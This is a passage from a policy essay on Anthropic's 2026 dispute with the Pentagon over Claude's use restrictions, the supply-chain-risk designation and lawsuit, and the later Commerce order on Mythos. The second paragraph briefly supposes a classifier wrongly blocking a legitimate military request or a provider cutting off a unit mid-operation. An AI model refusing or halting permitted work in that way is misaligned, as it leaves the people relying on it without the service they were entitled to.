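Earlier in 2026 the US military had the opposite worry, that a company might control what the military could do. The military was already using Claude, including during strikes on Iran. Anthropic did not allow Claude to operate fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control, or to carry out domestic surveillance. Defence officials insisted that the company allow all lawful military uses, according to Law Commentary's *Anthropic Sues Trump Administration Over Pentagon Blacklisting of Its AI Technology*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and on 3 March he designated it a national security supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. It said Hegseth had never explained how Claude posed such a risk and had called the technology "exquisite" a week before the designation,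 as Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting* reported. In June the company was still contesting the designation in court.

Anthropic had refused to loosen a restriction, which is different from ending a service. Still, any provider of a hosted model can stop it at any moment, and a classifier could mistake a legitimate military request for a violation. A unit that lost access during an operation would be in Belo's position with lives at stake. Officials can also argue that an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, while a company's executives don't. On the other hand, a company doesn't take over military policy by declining to sell one kind of service. The military can buy from other suppliers, and it has time to do so if it knows about the restriction before signing.

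A contract could deal with much of this. The provider would list the forbidden uses, promise not to switch the model off during an operation, and give several months' notice before ending the service. Disputes could go to an arbitrator with a security clearance. The provider would lose some control, since a forbidden surveillance programme might finish before the arbitrator ruled.

The dispute also made the June order look suspicious. Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection, and an official said no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Some evidence suggests the government wasn't only interested in Anthropic. On the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic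 model Mythos to some US companies*. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* notes that the public has never seen the criteria for the order. If Commerce had published them, outsiders could have checked whether it applied the same standard to a company that had not quarrelled with the Pentagon.
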